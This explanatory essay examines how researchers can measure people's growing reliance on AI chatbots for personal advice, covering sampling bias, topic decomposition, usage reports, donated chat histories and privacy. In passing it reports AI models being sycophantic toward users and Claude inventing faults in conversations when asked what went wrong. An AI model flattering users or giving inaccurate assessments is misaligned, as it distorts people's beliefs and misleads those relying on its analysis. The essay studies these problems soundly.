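- Users' lives had become harder, which they consider unlikely.
- Users had become more comfortable talking about their troubles.
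- More vulnerable people had begun rating conversations.

Claude also changed. The sharp rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Model changes matter most for distorted beliefs, because those ratings depend largely on what the AI does. A model that flatters users more will raise the rate even if their requests stay the same.

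Later models could also lower the rate of potentially distorted beliefs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a test in which new models had to continue real conversations where earlier ones had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. A fall in the rate in 2026 could therefore mean that Anthropic had improved Claude while its users relied on it as much as ever.

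Rated conversations are also a skewed sample, because people tend to rate what pleases or annoys them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. If users became more likely to rate conversations they liked, conversations with this potential would have become more common in the sample even if they hadn't on Claude as a whole. And as Claude made fewer technical mistakes, people would have had fewer to complain about, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

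### Separating a change of topic from a change within topics

Researchers can measure how much of a rise comes from a changing mix of topics. In this invented example, a classifier flags some conversations for possible distortion:

| Topic | Share of conversations, 2024 | Share of conversations, 2025 | Flagged, 2024 | Flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 10% | 20% | 5% | 6% |
| Other | 90% | 80% | 1% | 1% |

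1. Work out the total for each year. In 2024 it is 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.4%, and in 2025 it is 0.20 × 6 + 0.80 × 1 = 2.0%. The rise is 0.6 points.
2. Calculate the composition change. Personal topics gained 10 percentage points of the total. Over the two years their flagged rate averaged 5.5%, which is 4.5 points above that of other topics. Multiplying 0.10 by 4.5 gives 0.45 points.
3. Calculate the change within topics. The flagged rate for personal topics rose by one point, and those topics made up 15% of conversations on average. Multiplying 0.15 by 1 gives 0.15 points.
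4. Add the two. They come to 0.6 points, which matches the rise.

Three-quarters of the rise therefore comes from people talking about different things. Steps 2 and 3 use averages by convention. Using the 2024 rates and the 2025 shares instead would give a split of 0.4 and 0.2, and using the 2025 rates and the 2024 shares would give 0.5 and 0.1, so a careful report would include this range.

The total flagged rate can also change because users rate a different mix of conversations. Suppose that in 2024 users rate 900 technical conversations and 100 personal ones, with the flagged rates in the table, so the total is 1.4%. In 2025 Claude makes fewer mistakes, and users rate only 400 technical conversations. They still rate 100 personal ones, and the classifier still flags 5% of them. The total rises to 1.8%, although people's personal conversations haven't changed.

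A change within a topic can also come from a change in composition. Suppose the personal conversations consist of everyday questions, of which the classifier always flags 3%, and crises, of which it always flags 13%. If crises grow from 20% to 30% of personal conversations, the flagged rate for personal topics rises from 5% to 6%, as in the table. Sharma and colleagues' finding that rates rose within the riskiest subjects is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. It rules out a simple shift from software to relationships as the explanation, but people may still have shifted within the topic of relationships, for example from choosing a partner's birthday present to deciding whether to leave him.

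### What the company reports count

Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a study of ChatGPT use, published in 2025. WBUR (2025) reports that it covered 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and that 73% of them had nothing to do with work. Relationships and personal reflection were the subject of 1.9% of messages. Deming told Marketplace (2025) that using ChatGPT for companionship was also fairly rare, and that people mostly wanted practical guidance, such as a workout routine or a garden plan.

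The 1.9% is a share of messages, not people, so it is compatible with Pew's finding that about one American adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support or advice. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If one user in ten sent five messages a week about relationships and the rest sent none, those messages would make up 1.9% of the total.

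Relationship talk is also only a small part of delegated judgment, since decisions about whether to take a job or sell a house would fall under other headings. Belshaw, in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, quotes the study's estimate that 49% of messages were "asking", which means seeking information or clarification to inform a decision. That category is far too broad, since it presumably includes questions about how long to boil an egg. The share of messages in which people let ChatGPT decide something important is somewhere between the figure for relationship talk and 49%, but it can't be determined from either category.

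Palazzolo and Holmes report in *The Secrets OpenAI Revealed About ChatGPT* that during the study, non-work messages rose from 53% to 73% of the total in a year. If messages about relationships had stayed at 2.6% of non-work messages, that shift alone would have raised their share of all messages from 1.4% to 1.9%.

Anthropic's figures on personal conversations do not establish a trend, because the two studies used different categories and sampling methods. The earlier study found that 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective", a category that covered coaching, counselling, companionship, roleplay and relationship advice, according to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that about 6% of conversations sought personal guidance. This category includes careers, health and money, and relationships accounted for only 12% of it, or about 0.7% of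 all conversations. The newer study also filtered its sample for unique users, so heavy users had less influence on the result.

In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned also seeking help elsewhere, such as from relatives, professionals or websites. The true share is probably higher, because people can seek other help without mentioning it. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have consulted without it, and proposes interviewing people afterwards.

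Conversation counts can differ from what people report, even for ordinary office work. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) describes a comparison between tasks inferred from chats and tasks workers reported in a survey, which found a correlation below 0.4. The top 5% of tasks made up 57% of AI use in the chat data but 19% in the survey, partly because software assigned too many conversations to generic tasks.

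Outsiders can't check most of these reports. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, as saying, "There is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combined seven datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share. The combined data contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 people and 52 AI models, from 2023 to 2025.

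When the Observatory's researchers applied one company's filter to these conversations, it removed 48% of them. According to the Ready Thoughts blog post *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know* (2026), roughly half of the Observatory's conversations had nothing to do with work. That would explain the removals if the filter was meant to keep only work-related conversations.

A filter like that is reasonable in a report about jobs but misleading in one about how people live. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations are about relationships, and a filter keeps 52 of the 100, only one of them about relationships. The published share would be about 2% instead of 10%. The 48% doesn't show how much any company leaves out of its own reports, because the Observatory's users are different people. They are volunteers who contributed about five conversations each, and they are probably no more typical of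 the public than Claude's users.

### Following the same users

Comparing each person's conversations over time would remove much of the uncertainty about whether a trend only reflects a change in who uses AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) did this with ChatGPT or Claude histories donated by 52 people, and concluded that people are increasingly handing over beliefs, judgments and decisions to AI.

The way the researchers chose participants could have produced part of this increase. They accepted only people who regularly used AI for personal or subjective purposes and had already had more than 50 conversations. Suppose ten people try asking a chatbot for personal advice in 2024. Five like it and do it more every year, and five give it up. A study that recruits regular users in 2026 will find only the first five, and all of them will show an increase. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose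 people when they start using AI and include those who later stop.

In the donated chat histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, participants followed more of ChatGPT's suggestions over time, increasingly treated it as a companion, and disclosed more personal information. But ChatGPT also presented itself in more human terms over the same period. Even a perfect record of one person's conversations therefore reflects changes in both the person and the product.

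Many donated histories are also too short to show a trend. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of 303 users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI, of whom 167 agreed to donate conversations. Excluding people who had sent only screenshots left 130, and 63 of those had usable timestamps. Half of the 63 histories covered about two and a half hours or less.

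Nguyen and colleagues' results also depend heavily on whether they count conversations or messages. At least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as compulsive use or deferring important decisions to the AI, appeared in 63.2% of the companion conversations that weren't roleplay, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm to people or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of the conversations.

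Companies could follow far more people for longer, but they would again have trouble separating age, period and cohort, because a user's time on the service equals today's date minus the date she joined. Carrigan, in *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations*, quotes Anthropic's finding that long-standing users have a 10% higher success rate in their conversations. Anthropic says this could mean people learn with practice, or that early adopters were more sophisticated to begin with. If long-standing users also deferred to Claude more, the same two explanations would apply.

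### Words and forums

Researchers can still collect samples of public speech and writing from before ChatGPT, such as recordings from 2019, which preserve the words people used at the time. This gives public language a great advantage over chat logs.

Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied academic talks on YouTube and conversational podcasts, and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in speech after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had polished. Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek (2025) reduced that problem by using unscripted science and technology podcasts, and still found a moderate rise in AI-favoured words. Near-synonyms of these words showed no consistent change, so the rise wasn't simply due to podcasts becoming wordier.

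The shift to "delve" is probably small and not marked by any event, since nobody can say which day they began using the word. It doesn't show that people think differently. A lecturer who used to "explore" a question and now "delves into" it may reach the same answer for the same reasons. She may also have picked up the word from colleagues without ever using a chatbot. That would still be an effect of AI on the population, but not a result of her own reliance on it.

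To detect changes in thinking, researchers would have to compare the arguments people make. For example, they could collect unscripted discussions from before and after 2022 about whether adult children should care for their parents, and count how often speakers give each reason. If speakers increasingly gave the reasons that chatbots give most often, and dropped others, that would be better evidence than any change in vocabulary. The researchers would need to list the chatbots' reasons before looking at the later recordings, because otherwise they could always find some reasons that had spread.

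Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Gordon Burtch and colleagues (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow but none in Reddit's communities for programmers. They suggest that social ties helped keep people on Reddit.

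The fall in activity on Stack Overflow is good evidence that people changed where they ask questions. A programmer who takes an error message to ChatGPT may well get the same solution, but nobody else can find the answer later, and the stranger who would have helped never hears about the problem. The contrast with Reddit suggests that people are less ready to leave a community than a site they use mainly to get help, though both results are about programming.

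A fall in posts on a relationship advice forum would be harder to interpret. A man who posts about a quarrel with his brother may get 40 replies from people who disagree with one another, while a chatbot gives him one answer. Getting only one answer could change how he thinks about the quarrel, but the number of posts would fall either way. Researchers could look at the questions still posted, but if people take the simple ones to chatbots, the rest will seem more difficult even if nobody's life has become more complicated.

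Public posts can reveal worries that no company would find in its logs, since people also complain about AI they don't use. Rowe and colleagues found a steady increase in Reddit posts about grief over discontinued AI companions. But their data begin in January 2025, so they have no baseline from before chatbots, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. In a manual check, only 70% of the posts their filter kept were about AI harms. A trend can still be measured despite such errors if the error rate stays the same, but that becomes less certain as AI-generated posts spread.

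### Measuring long-term change without exposing people

Measuring whether a person has come to rely on AI more requires linking her conversations over months or years. Linked conversations also reveal the most about her. Two years of messages could reveal her employer, her illness and the state of her marriage, while a single message about a debt reveals little.

Removing names doesn't solve this. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, was run through software to remove personal details, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that later studies still found sensitive information in it. For *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), researchers linked WildChat conversations that seemed to come from one user at several internet addresses. They didn't try to identify anyone, but someone malicious could start from the same data.

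Companies have mostly dealt with the risk by publishing only totals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Sharma and colleagues used, which summarises conversations without anyone having to read them. OpenAI's study returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

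Totals can still reveal information about individuals, particularly if researchers follow a fixed group. Suppose a company reports that 20 of 100 users asked about divorce in March, then 19 of 99 in April after one person leaves. If nothing changed for the other 99, anyone who knows who left also knows that person had asked about divorce. Under its privacy rules, Anthropic currently avoids this by drawing a new random sample for every study, which also prevents it from running a panel study. It says it would have to reconsider its privacy assessment if it supported longitudinal research.

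Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a spring 2026 pilot that let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use Anthropic's data to study their own questions. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the groups were otherwise free to publish. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results, and they failed.

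The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people handed over tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. But people set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted Claude's output before using it. This suggests that much of what looks like delegated judgment when conversations are counted by topic is closer to getting help with a decision.

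The pilot also showed how fragile such results are. Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, and nobody can read the originals to catch mistakes. When asked what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will find something wrong even if nothing did. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions for that reason. Anthropic also chose the partners, all of whom it already knew, and found the process slow and expensive.

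Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies should have a duty to look for gradual harm. Someone who relies on an AI system for months can't easily notice how she is gradually changing, while the developer has the data to detect it. In Lange's view, a developer fails its users if it could find out about such harm and doesn't, even if it could not have prevented any. He wants independent reviewers with access to the monitoring systems and the authority to publish. He acknowledges that a company must observe its users more closely to fulfil this duty, which gives it more power over them.

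Lange thinks a developer's aggregate data would show a drift over several months, but this is true only if the developer links each user's conversations before adding them up. Otherwise, the total can stay flat while half of the users become more dependent and the other half less.

Some of the missing evidence could be collected without linking anyone's records. A company could apply the same classifier to a fresh random sample of all its conversations each month, publish the percentages by topic and delete the conversations on schedule. If Anthropic had begun this kind of repeated cross-section in 2024, Sharma and colleagues wouldn't have needed rated conversations to look for a trend. When the company adopts a better classifier, it would have to run the old and new ones on the same samples for a while, as survey researchers do with old and new wordings, because it can't reclassify deleted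 conversations.

The least intrusive way to study change within individuals is to follow volunteers who know what they are sharing and can withdraw. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tried a browser extension that asked people to reflect on a chatbot conversation just after it ended and again when they later sent a related email. The study had eight participants and lasted two weeks. A useful panel would need thousands of people for several years, and the volunteers would still differ from everyone else. Researchers could use the monthly totals to check whether the volunteers' mix of topics and flagged rates resembled those of all users.
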